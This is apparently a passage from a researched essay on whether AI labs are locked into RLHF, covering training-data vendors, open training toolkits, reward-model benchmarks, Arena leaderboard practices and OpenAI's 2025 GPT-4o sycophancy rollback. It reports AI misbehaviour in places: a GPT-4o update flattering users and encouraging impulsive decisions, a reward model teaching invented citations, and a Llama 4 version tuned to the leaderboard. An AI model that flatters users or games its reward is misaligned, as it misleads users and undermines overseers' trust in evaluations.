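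Teams new to RLHF offer another check, since they have no routine to protect. According to Lambert, many of them skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Cost is one reason. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, a podcast interview with Lambert, describes human preference data as too expensive even for the Allen Institute, which is backed by a billionaire's estate. Most of the alternatives these teams chose still score or compare finished answers, and experience of buying human data can't explain why, because they never bought any.

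## Do data vendors and their workers hold labs to one method?

A lab that stops buying comparisons usually has to buy something else, probably from one of the same few vendors. If those vendors sold only what suits RLHF, they could keep the whole field on that method, even though no single contract binds a lab for long.

### Who depends on whom

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruiting company, now finds lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to produce training data. In July 2026 The Information reported from the company's financial documents that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

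Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to its workers. Workers receive about two-thirds of it, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. So of the $614 million, roughly $410 million went to workers and $205 million stayed with Mercor.

Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, gives figures for three rivals. They cover different periods, so the table doesn't rank the companies.

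| Vendor | Revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 |
| Handshake | $1 billion | Annualised gross revenue of its AI data business, 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue in 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue in 2024 |

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the company's annualised revenue above $2 billion in June 2026, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, thinks it had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past year.

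Leading labs also spend heavily, roughly $1 billion a year each according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), but they spread the money across vendors. The $150 million Meta spent with Surge in 2024 was an eighth of Surge's revenue, and most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, judged such vendors important but "not absolutely crucial", since their customers have cut spending from time to time. If a lab loses a vendor, it can hire another, but the vendor loses a large part of its income.

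### From comparisons to simulated offices

Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人Pro how the work has changed, in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). At first, workers sorted spam or marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Then they picked the best of several model answers, producing the preference data that RLHF needs. Later, Mercor recruited mathematics olympiad winners and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write step-by-step solutions and set the marking criteria.

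Labs use these criteria as rubrics for work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis. Some tasks now have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than a hundred.

An RL environment adds a place for the model to act. In one of 硅星人Pro's examples, a manager writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and would like the trip arranged. The vendor has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. The model searches old messages to find out who the manager means, checks the calendar for clashes and makes the bookings. Each email has to change the simulated office as a real one would, and the vendor's software has to reset the office before the next attempt. Checking that an email went out isn't enough for grading, since the model may have written to the wrong person or forgotten an attachment. Whether the trip is well planned is still a matter of opinion,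 so an expert writes a rubric for that part.

The newer products therefore still use human judgement, but at an earlier stage. An expert's rubric sets the criteria for every answer the lab later scores with it, whereas a rater's comparison covers only two answers.

Mercor bought one maker of such environments, the New York startup Deeptune, in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent the previous two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. The purchase suggests that a large network of experts wasn't enough to compete in environments, which are mainly a software product. Contrary Research similarly argues that Surge's strong position in labelling doesn't automatically carry over to environments. Newer companies such as Prime Intellect and Mechanize build environments without having run a labelling business. However, Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a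 $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune, so the deal is imperfect evidence of demand.

Vendors have added these products without dropping the old ones. Contrary Research's profile of Mercor still lists ranking model answers for RLHF among its core services. By August 2026, however, Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product.

### Who asked for the new products?

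Labs seem to have led most of these changes. Mercor used to match overseas engineers with technology companies, but it changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. This account comes from *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Turing, another vendor, made a similar change after OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train a code-writing model.

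OpenAI changed its method before it moved work away from Scale, which is the opposite of what vendor lock-in would produce. It had moved on to models that reason and models that act as agents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had concluded over 6 to 12 months that Scale lacked the expertise it needed, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. Scale had begun recruiting people with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI increasingly bought from others, including Mercor.

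Vendors have some influence. Deeptune's team must have started work on its environments around mid-2024. Surge had set up a unit for environments by September 2025, more than a year later. Mahapatra also says that labs and vendors design some datasets together. We can't tell from the public record who had the idea in those cases, and vendors have a commercial reason to present themselves as responsive to customers. Still, no report describes a vendor persuading a lab to keep buying comparisons that the lab wanted to stop using.

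### Two sudden breaks

Labs have twice left a large vendor quickly. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Other labs had shown Scale's workers unreleased products and proprietary data, and feared that Meta would learn their plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with it in 2024, which was 17 per cent of Scale's revenue. According to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025 but was talking to Scale's rivals within days of the news. Two of Reuters' sources expected the split to happen quickly because of how labs write data contracts.

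Microsoft and xAI also pulled back. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out that work. The head of Handshake told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", though Handshake competes with Scale and has an incentive to say so. Google's exit was easier because it had already spent more than a year looking for additional suppliers.

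The second break came in spring 2026, when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used, and took about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the stolen files may have included labs' labelling instructions and training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and had not resumed it by late July. Meta could presumably send the work elsewhere, since it had a stake in Scale and had used Surge before. Mercor's annualised revenue still passed $2 billion in June.

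OpenAI investigated the breach but kept its Mercor projects running. That could mean that OpenAI found leaving too difficult, or only that it thought the risk was acceptable. The breaks by Google and Meta don't show how difficult leaving is either, because none of these reports covers what the two companies spent on the change or whether it delayed a model.

Even so, changing supplier seems to take less work than changing method. A lab that moves its comparisons to another vendor has to explain its guidelines to new raters and accept some poor early batches, but it keeps its reward model, training code and tests. If it moves from comparisons to process supervision instead, it has to change its guidelines, rating interface, training code and tests, even if it keeps the same vendor. In terms of the earlier switching rule, the breaks suggest that a new supplier adds little to C, the cost of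 conversion, but they don't show how large the rest of C is.

### What else can the workers do?

The workers whom 凤凰网 describes do much more than compare answers, which makes them less likely to hold a lab to one method. Some write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics or use them to score answers. Some write ideal answers or invent problems that the current model can't solve. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company for days and produce a hundred or more documents, which are then used to fill an RL environment. One team's name included the number 133, so there may be many such companies.

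Vendors move people between these jobs quickly. Katya, a former journalist, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then emailed her on a Sunday evening to offer work assessing real conversations with a chatbot, and asked her to sign a contract and join a briefing 45 minutes later. A later project resembled the first, but she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. Another worker was told for five weeks that her project was about to restart.

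Stopping work is cheap for the buyer because the workers bear much of the cost. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day each, or less than two hours' work at the average rate of $85 an hour that Contrary Research reported for October 2025. Neither Mercor nor its customers keep a permanent staff of raters they would have to retrain or dismiss.

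The mix of workers has also changed. By 2024, companies were paying doctors, lawyers and scientists for labels that generalists couldn't provide. "You now need a lawyer to label stuff," the head of one AI company told Fortune (2024). By mid-2025, a single expert annotation could cost $100. But specialists have not entirely replaced generalists. In August 2026, Surge's recruiting subsidiary was advertising $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineering, law, medicine and finance.

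Step labelling mostly needs specialists. Someone judging a proof or a diagnosis has to follow the reasoning closely enough to find the first mistake, even when the final answer is right. Vendors already sell similar work, in which some workers explain every step that led them to an ideal answer, in the style of a model's chain of thought. Finding a mistake in someone else's reasoning is a different task, but the same people could probably learn it. A vendor could check their work by mixing in solutions with known mistakes.

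Debate judging needs other skills. The judge has to weigh two arguments about a question they couldn't settle alone, notice when one side dodges a point, and avoid favouring the more fluent speaker. A specialist who already knows the answer would be a poor stand-in for the weaker judge that debate assumes, so a careful generalist might suit the job better. Such people exist, but there is no established product for this work, and neither 凤凰网 nor Contrary Research mentions debate judging in its account of what these workers do.

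Working conditions could be a bigger obstacle to good debate judging than workers' skills. Mercor's monitoring software records working time to the second. One writer turned it off while he read his instructions so that he would appear faster. After a retail specialist's time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half, she began breaking the vendor's rules by asking chatbots to help her write problems that chatbots couldn't solve. A debate judge under similar pressure might skim the arguments or ask a chatbot who won, and the lab couldn't rely on the verdict. A lab would have to pay judges for the time it takes to read carefully and find a way to check that they did.

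### Selling the same thing to everyone

Vendors might still steer the field through what they find profitable to sell. According to 硅星人Pro, the price of a dataset starts from what the experts earn in similar work and the hours they need, plus the cost of building and checking the product. Rubrics and environments suit this pricing well because a buyer can count and inspect the tasks, and step labels for process supervision suit it too. Debate judging suits it badly. In the cases that matter most, nobody knows the right verdict, so neither the vendor nor the lab can easily tell a good judge from a bad one. Interpretability-based signals hardly suit it at all, because the lab would have to compute them inside its own model, although a vendor could sell labelled examples of flattery for training a detector. If what sells does shape the field, it should hold back debate and interpretability much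 more than process supervision.

Popular methods also benefit from shared products, because vendors sell some datasets to several labs and make others for only one. Suppose an environment costs $3 million to build and five labs want it. Ignoring the vendor's profit, each lab pays $600,000. If only one lab wants a set of judged debates that costs the same to produce, it pays the full $3 million, so the debates have to be worth five times as much to that lab to justify the price. This is Arthur's increasing returns across the whole field, and it would happen even if every lab could change vendor overnight. No one has measured how strong the effect is.

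Data vendors may come under more pressure to sell common products. Mercor told investors that it expects AI startups and large companies outside the industry to bring in more revenue than the makers of foundation models by 2028. Foody writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that these customers use the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure as the labs. They mostly want agents that do particular jobs reliably. A lab looking for debate judges could then be a smaller customer with an unusual request.

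Labs have a defence against buying whatever vendors offer. 硅星人Pro reports that model companies have begun calculating the return on the data they buy and running ablations, which compare a model trained with a dataset to one trained without it. They blacklisted vendors whose data they found to be disordered. It isn't clear that labs run these tests before they pay, but a vendor with bad data risks losing later orders.

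Tests such as ablations are better at protecting a lab from useless data than from a mediocre method. A lab can use an ablation to check whether a set of rubrics improves a model trained in the usual way, but not whether debate would have improved the model more, because it has no debate data to compare.

### Labs that buy less

Chinese labs offer a rough comparison, because they came to American vendors later and seem to buy less from them. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. That is about $83 million each, roughly a twelfth of Hovde's estimate for a leading lab. The Forbes figure leaves out Chinese vendors, though, and rests on what two entrepreneurs heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor got only about 2 per cent of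 its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, but The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more of them as customers.

These labs do more than buy ready-made data. Tencent asked American vendors for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. Lambert visited several Chinese labs in 2026 and found that they tended to build their own reinforcement-learning data, according to a summary in bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026). Some labs buy more than others. One vendor told 硅星人Pro that DeepSeek has staff whose job is to buy data, while Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys any.

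Moonshot built Kimi K3 much as DeepSeek built V4, by training separate specialists and combining their skills in a final model. Moonshot's models should look unusual if vendors determined the method, so this similarity is evidence that vendors aren't the cause, but only weak evidence. Moonshot could have copied its method from published work, and the research firm SemiAnalysis believes it did buy environments from Surge for an earlier model.

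## Do reward-model software and staff skills favour familiar methods?

A vendor can sell a lab step labels in place of comparisons, but the lab can't use them without software that trains on them and staff who can tell whether the training is working. Labs keep their own software private, but three open toolkits do similar work: OpenRLHF, verl and TRL, which is made by the AI company Hugging Face. Developers download TRL about 3 million times a month, and verl has run on a model with 671 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). The toolkits show which programming problems have a public solution, but not how labs have solved them.

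### From a pair of answers to a reward

The software first needs data that marks one answer as chosen and another as rejected. Mintlify's *dataset formats*, a guide to TRL, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". OpenRLHF users also name the fields that hold the chosen and rejected answers. The training code then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a single score to each answer.

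During reinforcement learning, the software has to run several models together. Classic RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that needs four: the model in training, a frozen copy for measuring how far it has drifted, the reward model, and a critic that predicts the reward so that the algorithm can measure whether an answer did better than expected. OpenRLHF's suggested setup for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 48 graphics processors: 16 to write answers, 16 to train the model and 16 to run the critic. Writing the answers takes about 80 per cent of the time.

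The reward is the easiest part to replace. OpenRLHF's *agent training* can take it from a trained reward model, a server that returns scores over a network, or a short Python function, such as the automatic check in RLVR. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes a similar arrangement in verl, which accepts conventional reward models, generative ones and custom functions. A lab with software like this could move from RLHF to RLVR and keep most of its code.

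Hugging Face has learned to expect alignment methods to change. A separate reward model looked essential with PPO, but direct preference optimization didn't need one, and RLVR then brought scoring back, using programs that check answers. Hugging Face says code designed around the original kind of reward model would be "obsolete twice over by now". Its engineers therefore share as little code as possible between methods, and copy similar passages instead, so that they can change one method without breaking another. They once wrote shared code for AI judges, but almost nobody used it because it didn't match how people evaluated answers.

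Software can still make it hard for its users to switch. Two other projects, Unsloth and Axolotl, built their own tools on top of TRL, and for a time any setting that Hugging Face renamed could break them. This dependence is an example of David's first condition for lock-in, that parts have to fit together. Hugging Face now promises to keep a core of popular methods stable and puts newer ones in an experimental section, where the code may change at any time.

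### What would the alternatives need?

Process supervision needs a label for every step, and TRL has a format for this, with a prompt, a list of steps and a list of true-or-false labels. Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer*, the guide to TRL's program for training process reward models, includes an example problem about dividing 45 students by age. The first step in the solution is that a third of the class is under 11 "because 11 - 1/3 = 7". The equation is false, but the label marks the step as correct. The software will train on whatever labels it receives, so the lab still has to check them. Training is quick at small scale, taking about an hour on eight processors for a model with half a billion parameters.

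Labs can also collect step labels with a free interface. In Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the rater clicks the first wrong step and the tool marks every earlier step correct. The rating interface therefore adds less to the cost of switching than it first appears to.

Debate needs software that can train on an exchange between models. The normal case in OpenRLHF is one prompt, one answer and one reward. OpenRLHF's figure for how often this applies, 99 per cent of uses, looks like a rough estimate. However, labs that train agents need longer interactions, and the software written for them can also be used for debate. MARTI, a modified version of OpenRLHF, trains systems made of several language models. RLinf, another open toolkit, has built-in support for multi-agent training, according to its *Release Notes*. verl can now record several trajectories, or sequences of a model's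 actions, from one agent episode, which could let a lab train both debaters on the same exchange. The lab would still have to write the rules of the debate and add a judge.

An interpretability-based signal needs access to the model's internal activity during training. The custom reward function in OpenRLHF receives only text, so a detector placed there would not have that access. A lab could run the text through a second copy of the model and record the activity there, but it would have to keep updating the copy. It could instead change the training code, which already runs each answer through the model to calculate its probabilities. Both options are inferred from how the software works, and both look like ordinary engineering.

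The table shows what the open toolkits offer and when it appeared.

| Alternative | Support in open toolkits | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | OpenRLHF added training on step labels in version 0.4.5 | By May 2025 |
| Process supervision | Hugging Face moved TRL's step-label trainer to the experimental section | Between October 2025 and March 2026 |
| Process supervision | verl offered PRIME, an algorithm that uses process rewards | By March 2026 |
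| Debate | Developers released MARTI for training several models together | May 2025 |
| Debate | verl added several trajectories per episode | 2026 |
| Interpretability-based signals | OpenRLHF's custom reward function reads text only | October 2026 |

OpenRLHF seems to have dropped support for process supervision in 2026. A copy of its guide from January lists nine training scripts, including one for process reward models. By May, OpenRLHF listed only three scripts, for instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and ordinary reward models.

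That may not be a retreat to familiar methods, because the developers removed much else at the same time, including scripts for distillation and for several ways of using preference data. Hugging Face's *Releases* show that the version of TRL that made the step-label trainer experimental also made PPO experimental. PPO is the algorithm on which labs built RLHF, so the developers were probably not trying to protect the old method.

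Hugging Face decides which methods to move out of experimental status by weighing how much work they take to maintain against how many people use them. This could create a mild form of Arthur's increasing returns. A team that needs dependable code may avoid an experimental method, so the method gains few users and stays experimental. A large lab can avoid this problem by maintaining its own version, but a small team may not be able to.

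### Does a better reward model produce a better model?

Staff also need to know whether a new signal improves on the old one, which is difficult even for ordinary reward models. A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, but the lab wants good behaviour from the language model trained with it. This gap is called objective mismatch. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer in 95 of 100 test comparisons, and all five of its mistakes favour answers with invented citations. The language model may then learn in training to put invented citations in most of its answers, because they receive high rewards.

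Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. If two reward models both score the better of two answers higher, one by 1 and the other by 0.01, they are equally accurate, but training with the second would have almost no effect. In the earlier example with β at 1, a margin of 1 led to a preference of 2.7 to 1, whereas a margin of 0.01 would lead to about 1.01 to 1.

*RewardBench* (2024), by Lambert and colleagues, was the first widely used test of reward models, built from prompts paired with a chosen and a rejected answer. It soon became a poor way to compare the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

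Lambert also worked on its successor, RewardBench 2, with Malik and colleagues. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent taken from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. Five of the test's six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the subject. The sixth uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best in the published ranking reached 84.1 per cent.

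The researchers then checked what these scores predict. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in that quality (0.87² ≈ 0.76).

The benchmark scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Direct preference optimization on similar data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the same level. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the language model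 or had learned from different prompts.

A probable reason is that picking among finished answers leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning moves it towards answers that nobody has tested the reward model on. The results come from one language model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

This matters for lock-in because a lab can't use a cheap benchmark to choose between methods. A team with a promising step-by-step reward has to pay for full training runs to show that the reward is worth using. The team that runs the existing pipeline also needs these runs, but it has already done many.

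The benchmark can also test newer methods. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it to test AI judges, leaving out the questions with several right answers and asking each judge to choose among four shuffled answers. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the original RewardBench to test reward models built from a language model's internal activity and set up with 130 examples per category. Researchers have also made separate benchmarks for process reward models. These tests let newcomers show that their judges are accurate, but a model trained with an accurate judge may still be mediocre.

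### What do the staff know?

Malik and colleagues advise labs to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the model itself. Much of a recipe is knowing how fast the model should learn, how strongly to penalise drift and when to stop training. Staff carry this knowledge from one model to the next, so it outlasts any batch of labels.

Some of the preference for familiar methods is habit. Developers usually train reward models on their data only once because they fear the model will memorise it. But eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through the data twice. An experienced team can correct such a habit because it knows which setting to question.

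Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. Suppose a method's test score varies with its settings by a standard deviation of two points. A team that tries ten combinations of settings and reports the best will score about three points above the method's average. If another team tries a new method only once, that method has to be about three points better on average to match the reported score. Fishman and Hancox-Li's example of the neglected convolutional networks suggests this happens in practice, though that case did not involve comparing alignment methods.

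Software limits can also narrow a comparison. In their reinforcement-learning runs, Malik and colleagues used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the language model, because combining different systems was complicated to implement. The restriction was sensible, but it meant that the choice of reward models to test in training depended partly on how difficult the code was to write.

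The division of research effort probably matters for the same reason. A lab with forty people on reward models and four on debate will find more of the small fixes that make reward models work. Labs rarely disclose such staffing, and the count of AI papers by Klinger and colleagues doesn't separate alignment methods. Hugging Face's *TRL* can be used as a rough measure of effort on open software. Of its 16 training programs, nine train models on preferences or approval ratings and one on step labels. Seven of the nine are experimental, so developers have put much of their effort into variations on preference training that few people went on to use. This count covers only one toolkit, doesn't directly measure how labs divide their safety researchers, and can't separate the influence of existing skills from that of demand.

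### Cheaper code, same judgements

AI now writes much of labs' code, which should make it cheaper to rebuild training software. The effect on a lab's decision to switch methods depends on how much of the switching cost is software. In the earlier example, conversion cost $40 million and the new method brought in $15 million per model generation, so a lab expecting two generations would gain only $30 million and would keep its current method. If programming accounted for $15 million of the cost and AI reduced that to $3 million, conversion would cost $28 million and the lab should switch. If programming accounted for only $5 million, eliminating that expense would still leave a cost of $35 million, and the lab should keep its current method.

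AI coding tools also make the old pipeline easier to improve, which could reduce the new method's advantage. Test runs still need computing time, and faults in training code can be hard to notice. Hugging Face admits that people still judge training largely by "vibes", looking at rising reward curves and a few sample answers until they believe a run is working. It considers this way of checking runs even worse for AI agents than for people, and plans to have TRL give explicit warnings, for example when all the answers to a prompt receive nearly the same reward.

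The effect may be larger on trials than on full conversions, since a small trial needs new code but only a little new data. If AI reduced the cost of the invented lab's trial from $5 million to $2 million, the lab would come out $10 million ahead on average instead of $7 million. The trial would then be worth running even if inexperience made it miss a working method four times in five.

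## Do benchmarks reward the methods labs already use?

Labs often judge a new alignment method by its score on a benchmark that is older than the method. If the benchmark doesn't measure what the method improves, the lab sees only the method's drawbacks.

Suppose a lab trains two versions of a model and gives each 1,000 mathematics problems, marking only the final answers. The version trained in the usual way gets 800 right, 80 of them through faulty reasoning. The version trained with process supervision gets 790 right, 10 of them through faulty reasoning. The new version therefore scores 79 per cent on the benchmark, against 80 for the old one. If the lab counted only right answers with sound reasoning, the new version would score 78 per cent, against 72. A lab that trusted the benchmark would enter a negative number for g, the gain per model generation, in the earlier switching rule, and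 so would keep its old method even if switching were free.

### Does the effect reinforce itself?

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks do reward the methods labs already use, and compare benchmarks to IQ tests. If schools give more resources to children who score well on an IQ test, the other children may do worse on the next test partly because they got less. In the same way, researchers and funders favour the kinds of model that score well. Those models get better software and more careful tuning, and the neglected kinds fall further behind on the next similar benchmark.

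One of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. Seven of its eight tasks involve matching sequences of text, which transformers do especially well, and they ask how much this helped transformers take over the field. They can't answer because their position paper has no measurements of its own. GLUE may have helped the transformer spread, but it didn't produce the design, which researchers at Google had published a year earlier.

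Their example from computer vision is closer to alignment. Models recognise objects by texture much more than people do, and the standard tests don't penalise them for it. Two models can therefore get the same score for different reasons, and a lab that wanted its model to recognise objects the way people do wouldn't get a higher score for that work.

This feedback can hold back alignment methods only if labs base their decisions on benchmarks that suit the methods they already use, and if those benchmarks keep measuring the same things for years.

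### Arena's resemblance to preference training

Arena, a public voting site, began in 2023 as a Berkeley student project called Chatbot Arena and later operated as LMArena. Visitors write their own prompts, then choose between two models' answers or declare a tie. Counting wins alone would overrate a model that had been compared only with weak ones, so Arena estimates each model's rating with the Bradley-Terry formula, which labs also use to fit reward models. Excluding ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them, and a model rated 10 points above should win just over 51 per cent.

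Arena's procedure is much like fitting a reward model, except that it rates AI models instead of single answers. A lab that trains on people's comparisons is therefore optimising for something close to what Arena measures. If debate made a model's answers more accurate, the model's Arena score would rise only where voters could notice the improvement.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to measure how much training on Arena data improves a model's results. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from nothing to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its results on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what human voters would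 do. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it doesn't explain why the model improved so much more on ArenaHard than on other tasks.

Labs evidently value these votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, only eight months after it began, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. Labs pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use (Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*), so revenue could fall quickly if they lost interest. A company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those using the results to improve their models for user preferences, though Arena has an interest in saying so. By Hovde's estimate, Arena's revenue from all customers is only about a tenth of what one leading lab spends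 on data in a year.

A better Arena score doesn't always require human comparisons in training. In November 2026 Arena reported training a model with rewards from AI agents that tried out the applications the model had built. The model gained 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57 per cent of votes against a model it had previously tied with. A new method can do well on an old benchmark if it improves something voters easily notice, such as whether an application works.

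### Choosing among 27 unreleased models

Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned with how companies use Arena before a launch. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten unreleased models on the site in the first three months of 2025.

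The highest of several scores reflects luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap was within the expected noise, as Arena points out. But a company that published only the higher score would gain from that noise. If 27 identical models each had a margin that wide, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

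Singh and colleagues also give two much larger figures from a simulation, but neither is good evidence of what Meta gained. The figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena replies that the size of the effect depends on how much variation the researchers chose to assume.

When a lab tests several versions of a model on Arena and keeps the top scorer, real differences between the versions matter more for lock-in than luck does. Arena argues that a lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find it. That holds if "better" means more popular with voters. A lab that chooses among 27 candidates by Arena score will drop one that reasons more reliably if another makes a better first impression.

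Surge AI, a data vendor, says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for the Arena leaderboard, and that when asked the time, this version gave bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. Surge sells judgements by paid experts, while Arena's voters work for free, so it has a commercial reason to criticise Arena.

The two sides also dispute whether Arena favours large companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which labs can use for training. If so, Arena adds to the increasing returns that Arthur described, because the labs with the most models on the site get the most training data. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also says that any company may test as many versions as capacity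 allows, and that this policy has been public since March 2024.

Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The programmer Simon Willison was nonetheless disappointed that Arena's first reply avoided the central complaint, that companies could hide their lower scores. Arena later said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

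### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please people instead of being honest or giving good advice is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to a combination of changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

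Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Managers had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and they decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

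A method that reduced sycophancy would have shown no benefit on the standard tests, and it might have done worse in the user trial, since people liked the flattering version. This is the clearest public case of a lab's measures of success missing something the lab had said it wanted.

The older reward signal, however, had restrained the problem and the new one made it worse, so this isn't a case of a lab clinging to an old method. Weak tests can let a bad change through as easily as they can block a good one.

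Within days, OpenAI was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an early trial that users could opt into. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these promises after an embarrassment, and they don't show how it has weighed such evidence since. They do suggest that a missing test is easy to add once a failure has made the need obvious. Process supervision, debate and interpretability are partly meant to catch failures that users wouldn't notice, so their value may never become obvious in this way.

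### How long does a benchmark last?

Labs have replaced their coding benchmarks in much less than a decade, so methods tuned to those benchmarks have had less time to build up a large advantage.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) launched a benchmark that became the standard test of AI programming. It contained 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The model had to change the code for each one, and hidden tests checked whether the change worked. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

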